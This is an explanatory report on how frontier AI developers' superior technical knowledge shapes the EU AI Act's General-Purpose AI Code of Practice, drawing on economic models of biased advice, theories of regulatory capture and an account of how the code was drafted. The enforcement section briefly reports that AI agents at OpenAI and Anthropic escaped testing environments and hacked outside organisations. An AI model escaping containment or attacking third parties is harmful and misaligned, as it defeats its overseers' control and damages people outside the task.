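# Expertise asymmetry when frontier AI developers help write their own safety rules

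## What are frontier AI safety rules, and who takes part in writing them?

Frontier AI safety rules are the laws, codes, technical standards, official guidelines and company pledges that govern how frontier developers test, protect and release their models. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the limit of current capability. They know far more about their own models than the officials, academics and campaigners who write or contest the rules, and governments often ask them to help write them. Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads to policy that serves the industry against the public interest. But people who have never trained or tested such a model may struggle to write a rule that works.

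Most of these rules cover the same few practices, and nearly all of those practices appear in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework stating when it will test a model, what level of risk it will accept and who inside the company is responsible for the decision. Before release, the company tests the model for dangerous capabilities, partly by having people attack it on purpose. The dangers include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

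The company also has to secure the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises model developers. It has two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure. The code is unusually detailed on external evaluation, or testing by people independent of the developer. Unless an equally safe model is already available, signatories give outside evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safety restrictions. They also promise not to retaliate against good-faith testers who publish their findings.

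### Five kinds of rule

The same practice, such as testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, can appear in any of five kinds of text, which differ in who writes them and in their legal force.

| Kind of rule | Who holds the pen | Legal force | EU example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislators | Binding, with penalties | The AI Act of 2024 |
| Code of practice | Drafters whom a public authority appoints or invites | Voluntary, but a signatory can use it to show that it obeys the statute | The EU code |
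| Technical standard | Expert committees of standards bodies | Voluntary, but a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of compliance | AI standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC |
| Agency guidance | Officials | Shows how the agency reads the law; courts can disagree | The Commission's guidelines for model providers |
| Voluntary commitment | The company, alone or with others | None of its own | A developer's published safety policy |

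Statutes tend to leave the technical content open. *Article 55* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but leaves others to work out what the state of the art is. The EU code is much more detailed, but it has each signatory write its own framework, with its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the company must justify and show to the AI Office unredacted. Roughly, the more technical the text, the more of it developers write themselves. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's reliance on industry self-governance, through codes and standards, could dilute the limits on AI agents (systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human oversight). They predict this from the structure of the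 law and do not measure the effect.

The instruments in the middle rows of the table have more force than they may seem to. A company can ignore a harmonised standard, but if it follows one, public authorities bear the burden of disproving that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Guidance can matter just as much. The Commission's guidelines help to identify a general-purpose model by whether its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and whether it can generate language, or images or video from text. Officials chose that number, which helps to determine which companies have duties under the Act.

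### The AI Act and its Article 56

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A general-purpose AI model, in the Act's terms, is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the company that develops it and puts it on the market is its "provider". Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, every provider must:

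- keep technical documentation, including test results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give the firms that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for a large-scale risk, such as one to public health or public security, that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack.

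Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating codes of practice, which turn these few paragraphs into instructions that an engineer could follow. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reprints the article in its 2024 wording, which was in force while the EU code was being drafted. The AI Office "may invite all providers of general-purpose AI models" and national authorities to participate in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, industry, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process".

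The difference in wording has limited weight, since both groups "may" take part and neither has a right to. *Recital 116*, one of the explanatory notes at the head of the Act, is no firmer. Under it, providers "could be invited", and the AI Office could consult civil society and experts "where appropriate". Article 56 also requires the AI Office to aim for codes that take due account of everyone with an interest, including the people AI affects. Still, the legislators placed the companies among those who draw up a code and most other people among those who help. In practice, thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office, rather than either group, led the drafting of the EU code, with input from more than 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission.

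### What a company gains by signing

The code is voluntary. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, have judged it adequate, so signatories may rely on it to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code, and that the AI Office will presume good faith if a company has not implemented everything straight after signing. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission also offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

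Under Article 53, only harmonised standards carry a presumption of compliance with the Act, so MediaLaws goes too far in crediting the code's signatories with one. The code's own objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Signing gives a developer a convenient way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still find against it.

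A provider that does not sign the code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures in a gap analysis. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The wording of the code therefore matters even to companies that reject it, because the AI Office proposes it as the standard of comparison for them too.

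By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies and organisations as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, as Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) record in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. Signatories may withdraw at any time and, if the code changes, can decide whether to sign the new version.

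### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Acting through the AI Office, it can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the amendments were still being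 negotiated.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In accidents that summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission questioned both companies about the accidents in October. By late November it had asked for more detail, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

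Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from testing. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which the Commission could cite to argue that the Act applies.

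### Who takes part, and why developers are invited

Other groups usually take part alongside developers and officials. Trade associations represent many companies, often including firms that only build on other companies' models. Civil society participants include digital-rights groups, safety campaigners and consumer bodies. In the EU process, rightsholders such as authors and publishers also took part, because developers train models on their work. Academics advise, and in the EU some did the drafting. Officials organise the process and may later have to enforce the rules. Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, employ technical staff who examine models, so they are among the few participants outside the companies with first-hand test results.

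These groups want different things from the same provision. On copyright, Marcelin and Apraxine write that rightsholders preferred strict technical measures and providers preferred more freedom. They describe the law as uncertain enough that the code could have taken either approach.

The European Commission's March 2025 page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says providers got dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, in addition to their seats in the full meetings, because they are the "main addressees" of the code. Recital 116 contains another reason to include them, which is that codes should reflect the state of the art. Much of the state of the art in testing and securing frontier models exists only inside the companies that develop them. These companies also know what a given test costs and whether a team can finish it before a release, which an outsider would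 mostly have to guess.

Drafters also have a political reason to involve developers, since a voluntary code that no major developer signs would not achieve much. Marcelin and Apraxine call the signatures of all major providers an important step in implementing the Act. These reasons support asking developers what they know, but they do not show that developers should meet the drafters in sessions closed to other participants, a practice that critics such as MediaLaws oppose.

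### Expertise, money and refusal

Expertise asymmetry is a gap in technical knowledge between the developers subject to a rule and the people who write or contest it. The gap can include basic facts. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in follow-up questions how many incidents had happened. The newsletter also summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about evaluation results.

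Developers have advantages besides knowledge, and the effects of these are easy to mistake for effects of knowledge. One is money, which pays for lobbyists, lawyers and staff with time to read drafts. MediaLaws argues that the tight schedule of the EU process favoured large organisations with people to spare, and a rich company would have had this advantage even if it knew nothing about AI. Developers can also refuse to sign a voluntary text, sign only part of it or walk away later. Meta and xAI have both used this power, which a company can do without explaining its decision.

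A rough way to separate these advantages is to imagine that the officials knew everything the company knows. Any influence the company would then lose came from its expertise. A threat not to sign would still work on a fully informed official, and a large legal department could still send in more comments than a small charity. The advantages are harder to separate in real cases, partly because companies can also use money to hire researchers. When a company tells the drafters that a measure is technically impossible, it may be giving honest expert evidence, hinting that it will not sign, or both. An official who cannot check the claim has little chance of telling which.

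Refusing to sign the code also gives a company less leverage in the EU than refusing a purely voluntary commitment with no statute behind it. The Act still binds companies that do not sign. And if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, Article 56 in its 2024 wording would have allowed the Commission to set common rules itself.

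## How does knowing more give a developer influence over a rule?

The influence a developer gains from its private knowledge depends mainly on whether others can check its claims and whether officials can judge how far its interests differ from the public's. Economists have studied advice from biased experts since the early 1980s, and some of their results support giving the expert more say.

### What developers know, and who can check it

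| What the developer knows | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| What a model can do | Partly. Anyone can test a released model, but an unreleased one requires the company's permission or a legal power. If the model passes a test, it has the ability. If it fails, the testers may just have used the wrong prompts. |
| Results of the company's own tests | Yes, if the company shares the model version and the test set-up so that others can repeat the test. Nobody can repeat a test they have never heard of. |
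| Incidents | Sometimes. An outside victim can report an accident. If there is no outside victim, the evidence sits in company logs and with staff. |
| Cost and feasibility of a safeguard | Cost only roughly, from accounts and staff estimates. A claim that a safeguard is impossible fails if a rival already uses it. |
| Future plans | No. Outsiders can only compare what the company later does with what it said. |

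The organisations that AI agents hacked in summer 2026, such as Hugging Face, could have reported the attacks themselves. If the agents had damaged only their own developers' systems, the AI Office would have depended on those developers to report the damage.

Companies can also withhold information. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from interviews with 17 AI policy experts. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies revealed little about what was in their training data. Some companies said they had no information about how their data suppliers treated workers, a claim that is hard for outsiders to disprove.

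Whether officials can check a claim also changes how they should interpret a developer's silence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economic theory paper, divides most models of expert advice into two groups: "verifiable disclosure" models, in which the expert can withhold information but cannot lie, and "cheap talk" models, in which the expert can say anything without penalty.

Suppose officials know a company has a test result, which it can show them but not fake. If the company refuses, they can assume the result is bad. A company with a mediocre result then gains by showing it, since silence would look worse, and in theory only companies with the very worst results stay silent. This reasoning fails if officials do not know the test took place, so requiring companies to list every test could be valuable even if they do not have to publish the results. The reasoning also applies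 less to claims about cost, feasibility and plans, which are harder to verify.

### A model of advice from a biased expert

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of cheap talk, in which an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both of them. *Lecture 4* of a graduate economics course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a simple version that fits a developer advising a regulator.

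The regulator must choose how lenient a rule should be, on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 1 (most lenient). The rule might set how long a company can wait between safety tests. The right level depends on facts that only the developer knows, and the regulator considers every level from 0 to 1 equally likely. The developer always wants the rule to be more lenient than the right level by an amount *b*, and the regulator knows *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and that side's ideal level.

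The regulator cannot rely on exact advice in this setting. Suppose the right level is 0.40 and *b* is 0.05. If the regulator believed the developer's figure, the developer would report 0.45. If the regulator learned to subtract 0.05, the developer would report 0.50, and so on. But Sobel and Crawford proved that vague advice can be credible. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the developer reveals only which of several ranges the right level falls in.

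A regulator who hears a range chooses its midpoint. At the boundary between two ranges, the developer must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so its ideal, which is *b* above the boundary, must lie halfway between them. Each range must therefore be 4*b* wider than the one below it.

With *b* at 0.05, each range is therefore 0.2 wider than the last. Three ranges fit on the scale, with widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. Four would not fit, because even if the first had no width, the other three would add up to 1.2.

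| Developer's message | Right level lies between | Width | Rule the regulator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be strict" | 0 and 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Be moderate" | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| "Be lenient" | 0.467 and 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

A developer's message is most precise when it goes against the developer's own interest. A regulator who hears "be strict" knows the right level to within 0.133, while one who hears "be lenient" learns little more than that it is somewhere in the upper half. So officials have reason to give more weight to a developer's statement that a capability is dangerous, or that a safeguard is cheap, than to a complaint that a test is too expensive.

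Without advice, the regulator would set the rule at 0.5 and have an expected squared error of 0.0833. The three messages cut this to 0.0159, about a fifth as much. If *b* were 0.01, seven messages would be possible and the error would be 0.0033. These are best cases. Wolitzky points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the developer's messages carry no information and the regulator ignores them.

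In this model, the regulator picks the middle of each range, so the rule is too strict as often as it is too lenient. The developer's private knowledge therefore makes rules less accurate, but not more lenient on average. This inaccuracy also hurts the developer, whose expected loss is 0.0184 and would fall to 0.0025 if it could prove what it knows. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to accept outside checks that would help officials believe it.

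With *b* at 0.3, each range would have to be 1.2 wider than the one below it, which is impossible on a scale of length 1. Only one range remains, so the regulator learns nothing from the advice and goes back to choosing 0.5. In this version of the model, advice becomes useless once *b* reaches 0.25.

### Letting the developer write the rule

A regulator could also let the developer write the rule. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that someone who depends on a better-informed agent does better to delegate the decision than to ask for advice, unless their interests conflict too much relative to the uncertainty. In the example, a developer that writes the rule uses everything it knows but makes the rule too lenient by exactly *b* every time, so the expected squared error is *b*². With *b* at 0.05, this is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the error with advice.

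With *b* at 0.3, delegation produces an error of 0.09, which is worse than ignoring the developer. This assumes the developer is free to write a rule more lenient than 1, even though no such rule could be right. If the regulator sets a ceiling of 1, the error falls to 0.072, and with the best possible ceiling, 0.7, it falls to 0.054. Both are better than ignoring the developer, even though its advice would be worthless. The EU roughly follows this pattern. The AI Act sets duties in the statute, and the EU code then has each company write its own safety framework. But a ceiling helps only if officials can tell when a company has exceeded it.

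The squared error also treats a rule that is too lenient as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount. This may be badly wrong for rules meant to prevent disasters. A developer who writes the rule always errs towards leniency, while a regulator who writes it can choose to err towards strictness. If lenient errors do vastly more harm, the regulator should write the rule even when *b* is small.

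Later papers found other reasons for a decision-maker to keep control. In Dessein's model the expert already has its knowledge, whereas in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* the expert chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision studies only what matters for its own preferred choice, but one who has to persuade the decision-maker may gather information that is useful to both, so asking for advice can work better than delegating. Frontier developers are in a similar position, since they decide which tests to run. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) found that keeping control and asking for advice can also be better when the decision-maker is unsure of the expert's bias. Officials usually are unsure, because they rarely know how much a given safeguard would cost the company.

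### Where real drafting departs from the model

The least realistic assumption is probably that the regulator knows *b*. An official who underestimates the bias corrects for too little of it, and the rule is more lenient as a result. An official who believed everything the developer said would choose the developer's preferred rule, just as if the developer had written it. So when officials misjudge a developer's motives or let it write the text, its knowledge can tilt rules in its favour rather than just make them less accurate.

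The model also has only one question and one adviser. Real codes have dozens of provisions, which gives officials more ways to get honest answers. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to make a sale but does not care which good the buyer takes. The seller can truthfully report which is better, and in his example this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer that would pay the same for either of two tests has little reason to lie about which one detects more. An official may learn more by asking the developer to compare the tests than by asking how strict the rule should be.

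Several advisers can expose each other's exaggerations. Under some conditions, two biased experts will reveal everything they know, because the decision-maker can respond to a disagreement in a way that hurts both. They are much less likely to do so if they agree beforehand on what to say, which developers can do through trade associations. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus".

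Developers may know how often a model helps with a dangerous task and what a filter costs, but this does not tell them how much risk the public should bear in return for cheaper or faster AI. An official who asks a developer "what threshold is reasonable?" may assume that the developer knows the right level, but the answer mixes facts that the developer knows better with a value judgement on which it has no special authority.

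The developer in the model can also only talk, whereas a real one can threaten not to sign a voluntary code. Real officials have limited time and their own loyalties, which are the subject of much of the literature on regulatory capture.

### Theories of capture

In his classic 1971 theory of regulation, the economist George Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while the cost is spread so thinly over everyone else that hardly anyone finds it worth organising against. In Stigler's account, the industry often wants more regulation because strict rules keep new competitors out.

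The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in the US, applies this theory to AI safety through the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors. In the institute's version, sincere safety advocates supply the moral case for strict AI rules, and large developers use those rules to burden smaller rivals. The developers' technical knowledge helps them do this. For instance, they can help define legal categories of developer so that most of the compliance cost falls on others.

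This strategy is plausible, but the institute does not identify an AI rule that came about this way. Most of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues feared the opposite result, weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. The direction of a developer's bias matters a great deal to an official receiving its advice, because if the developer wants strict rules to hurt its rivals, its calls for strictness are the least informative part of that advice.

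The R Street Institute instead recommends private governance, such as competing standards bodies and insurers. But these organizations would have to learn about models from the same developers, and some of the interviewed experts worried that private auditors and standards bodies are also vulnerable to capture.

Wendy Wagner, an American legal scholar, described a different route, which she called information capture. A company can gain control over a rule by sending the regulator so much complicated material that its staff can't assess it all, even if none of it is false. Officials run out of time, groups with less money stop following the detail, and the remaining discussion takes place among people the industry employs. This theory is easier to test than most, for example by counting who supplies the evidence in US public comments. Wei and colleagues use "information capture" more broadly,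 to include setting the agenda and withholding facts, and call Wagner's mechanism "information overload".

Even without pressure, officials can also come to see a problem as the industry does. James Kwak, writing about financial regulation, called this cultural capture and said it can happen through shared identity, personal relationships or status. In AI, technical knowledge is a source of status. According to one interviewee, executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that "builders" who understand the technology are not afraid of it. An official who accepts this will treat a job at a frontier developer as proof of good judgement and will stop correcting for the developer's bias. However, no interviewee suggested that regulators already identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance.

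### How to tell whether a rule is captured

Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Their definition draws partly on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who warned against inferring capture merely because a rule matches what the industry wanted.

Suppose developers ask the drafters to remove an annual test from a draft rule, and the drafters remove it. The test may have detected nothing, in which case the public loses nothing. The drafters may have planned to drop it anyway, or academics may have made the same objection. To show capture, a critic needs evidence of what the drafters would have written without the developers and a defensible argument that this version would have been better for the public.

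The second requirement is hard to apply because people have different goals for AI regulation. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about safety could agree on every fact about how a deletion happened and still disagree about whether it was capture.

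Disagreement between a rule and an industry's public position is also weak evidence. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. A company may also attack a rule it has already weakened.

### Evidence from interviews and news reports

Wei and colleagues conducted their interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in US research organisations, think tanks and government. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. They then counted the interviews in which each one came up as important:

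| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Information management, mostly withholding facts | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Several of these channels involve expertise. Agenda-setting includes choosing metrics for safety or fairness and promoting a company's existing practices as the default for regulation. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Steering a discussion towards technical detail can also exclude people who have a stake in the decision but no engineers.

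Only one interviewee mentioned information overload. This is weak evidence against Wagner's theory, because no US agency was enforcing a binding rule on general-purpose AI at the time of the interviews, so companies had less reason to flood an agency with technical material.

The counts measure what informed people thought was important, not how often companies used a channel or whether it changed a policy. The list probably prompted some of the answers. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so it had no current insiders to confirm or dispute the claims about withheld information. Wei and colleagues report that most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy.

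For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms range from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and governments repeating the industry's framing. According to the study's summary, the most common were influence over public narratives and evasion of the law.

Birhane and colleagues took 25 articles from a collection that experts had built while discussing capture, and 75 from Reuters coverage around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three global AI summits. All of the experts' articles contained at least one mechanism, as did 64 of the Reuters ones. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so the results depend heavily on the choice of articles.

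The results also depend on who labels the articles. Two researchers labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no labels in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This made the labelling more careful, but another pair of researchers might have reached quite a different total.

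The study lists tactics and the arguments that accompany them. The claim that "regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15%. The argument closest to expertise asymmetry, that lawmakers do not understand the technology, was among the less common. Companies may still use it often, since they would mostly make technical objections in meetings and written comments that reporters never see.

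Birhane and colleagues say their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected regulatory outcomes. Under the interview study's two-part definition, the 249 instances are therefore cases of possible influence, and their total does not measure how much regulation companies have captured. The list also fits the EU code awkwardly, because it defines "direct involvement in rulemaking" as taking part without a legal mandate or authorisation, whereas Article 56 of the AI Act expressly allows the AI Office to invite providers.

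### The case for developer participation

Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly where it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing. The advice model supports this view, since even advice from a developer with a known bias of 0.05 removes about four fifths of the regulator's expected error.

Excluding developers can also make a rule too lenient. In the model, a regulator who hears nothing from the developer sets the rule at 0.5, even when the right level is lower. The regulator loses the developer's warnings as well as its excuses, and the warnings are more precise. In practice, developers may be the first to notice that a standard test no longer detects a dangerous ability, or that a safeguard in a draft is easy to bypass.

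Companies sometimes have good reasons to help, too. One interviewee said that badly designed regulation is bad for business, so companies may want rules that work. Another thought that some companies could sincerely support protecting public health and safety. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave Congress a mix of points that suited the company and helpful information that an official who refused to listen would have missed.

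Dickinson responds to the same gap in knowledge by proposing to rely instead mostly on existing general law, such as the law on fraud and compensation for harm. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing information that technology-specific rules need, and that large companies will shape those rules anyway. His approach would somewhat reduce what drafters need to know, but a court deciding whether a developer was careless would also need to know what tests were possible and what they cost. The parties would then argue about the developer's private knowledge after the harm instead of before it.

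A developer's claim that a test would delay each release by a month is more useful when a rival or an academic can hear it and object. The exception is information a company would not discuss in front of competitors, such as an unpatched security weakness or a trade secret.

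## Who drafted the EU code, and who had access to the drafters?

Thirteen outside experts, the chairs, wrote the EU code between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office required them to have no financial interest in the result. But it let developers discuss the text with them in closed workshops, while most other participants were limited to written comments and crowded online meetings. The chairs' independence probably offset part of this advantage, but it could offset much less of the advantage companies had in the last few months, when they reportedly saw text that others did not.

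One of the co-chairs later published the main insider account of the process. The chairs had to sign a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's approval, so the co-chair could explain how the process worked but reveal little of what companies said in the workshops. The co-chair is also assessing a process they helped run.

### From consultation to final text

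In July 2024, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) asked the AI Office to involve civil society and academics as well as companies, according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). Commissioner Thierry Breton replied that people could take part through an open call, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help*. The AI Office published the call on 30 July, along with a public consultation that closed on 18 September. Technology companies asked for more time to respond to the consultation, according to Euronews' *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation* (2024).

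The AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024) set different entry conditions for different groups. A model provider needed existing or planned operations in the EU. A civil society or rightsholder organisation had to be present in the EU already, have a legitimate interest and represent a wider group. Academics could join from anywhere if they had relevant expertise. A Californian campaign group with no EU presence was therefore ineligible, even though a Californian company could join if it planned to operate in the EU.

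Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). Participants could join any of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and the others on assessing systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and companies' internal risk management.

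| Text | Published | Form | Written feedback behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages | 427 submissions to the opening consultation |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages | 354 submissions on the first draft |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents | 336 submissions on the second draft |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters | Comments on the third draft, due by 30 March 2025 |

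In the opening statement to their *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), report submission counts that fell by about a fifth from the first round to the third. Anyone with an interest could answer the opening consultation, but only participants and observers could comment on the drafts, so the drop is poor evidence that people gave up.

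The chairs had 35 days to hold meetings on the first draft, process 354 submissions and produce a second draft nearly twice as long. The third draft took 82 days and came out about three weeks later than planned. The final code took another 121 days and missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission published no drafts during those last four months, so most participants could not see what the chairs were changing.

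The timetable also made it harder to comment well. Written comments on the second draft were due by 15 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The AI Office scheduled the working-group meeting on company governance for 16 January and the one on copyright for 17 January. Participants could not use what they learned at these meetings in their written comments. The provider workshops came a week later, so companies could discuss the draft with the chairs after everyone else had finished.

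### How the AI Office chose the chairs

The idea of an independent chair came partly from an earlier EU code, on disinformation. Many auditors thought the companies had done too little under its first version, in 2018. The Commission then pressed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and got the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer (2024), who tell this history in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, say the AI Office used that process as a blueprint. They expected the chairs of the new code to be very influential, as "de facto pen holders", and thought their independence would be crucial. But they predicted that developers would still dominate the drafting because of their additional workshops.

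The AI Office judged candidates for chair on their expertise, their ability to run a large drafting process and their independence. A chair could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and candidates had to declare any direct or indirect interest in the code. The AI Office said only that it "might" publish these declarations, so outsiders had no guarantee that they could check them. It did not pay the chairs, although the job took time every week, and some weeks much more. Unpaid work like this suits people who already have a salary from a university or research institute.

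Six days before the kick-off, three MEPs were questioning how the Commission was making the appointments, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs responsible for AI models' code*. The appointees the Commission then announced were mostly computer scientists and AI governance researchers. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP, chaired the group on internal governance. The appointees also included Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute as a government adviser, and Alexander Zacherl, who had helped build its technical team. Two law professors led the copyright work. Eight of the thirteen appointees worked at institutions outside the EU, three of them at Stanford. Zenner and Kutterer had recommended appointing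 well-known international experts, partly because this might make non-EU companies more willing to accept the code.

Some lobbyists disliked the choice. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warns of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The objection seems to be that academics and policy researchers would write rules without knowing how a frontier developer works.

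The objection has some force. The biographies that the European Commission published mention only one past job at a frontier developer, Zacherl's at DeepMind, where he worked on simulated environments for AI agents. No biography mentions experience of deciding whether to release a frontier model or of protecting one from theft, and the code covers both. But several chairs had studied or built AI systems for years, so they were much harder to mislead about the technology than a typical official. Anyone running a frontier developer at the time would also have failed the independence test. The AI Office might have found a better compromise by appointing someone who had recently left such a company and sold their shares.

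The rule on interests could not ensure that the chairs were neutral about regulation. Schaake, for example, had written *The Tech Coup*, a book critical of technology companies' power. A developer could reasonably worry that the chairs would lean towards strict rules. But outsiders can learn a chair's opinions much more easily than a company's private estimate of what a test would cost, and with thirteen chairs, no single person's opinions decided the text.

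### What the chairs could and could not decide

The AI Office described the chairs' main task as synthesising other people's comments, but in practice the chairs wrote the text. Unlike the expert committees that draft European standards, they did not have to seek consensus and could adopt rules that some or even most participants rejected. According to the co-chair, they did adopt such rules, and they sometimes drafted in ways that the AI Office and the Commission did not welcome. The co-chair knows of no other EU instrument short of legislation that outside experts have drafted in a similar way.

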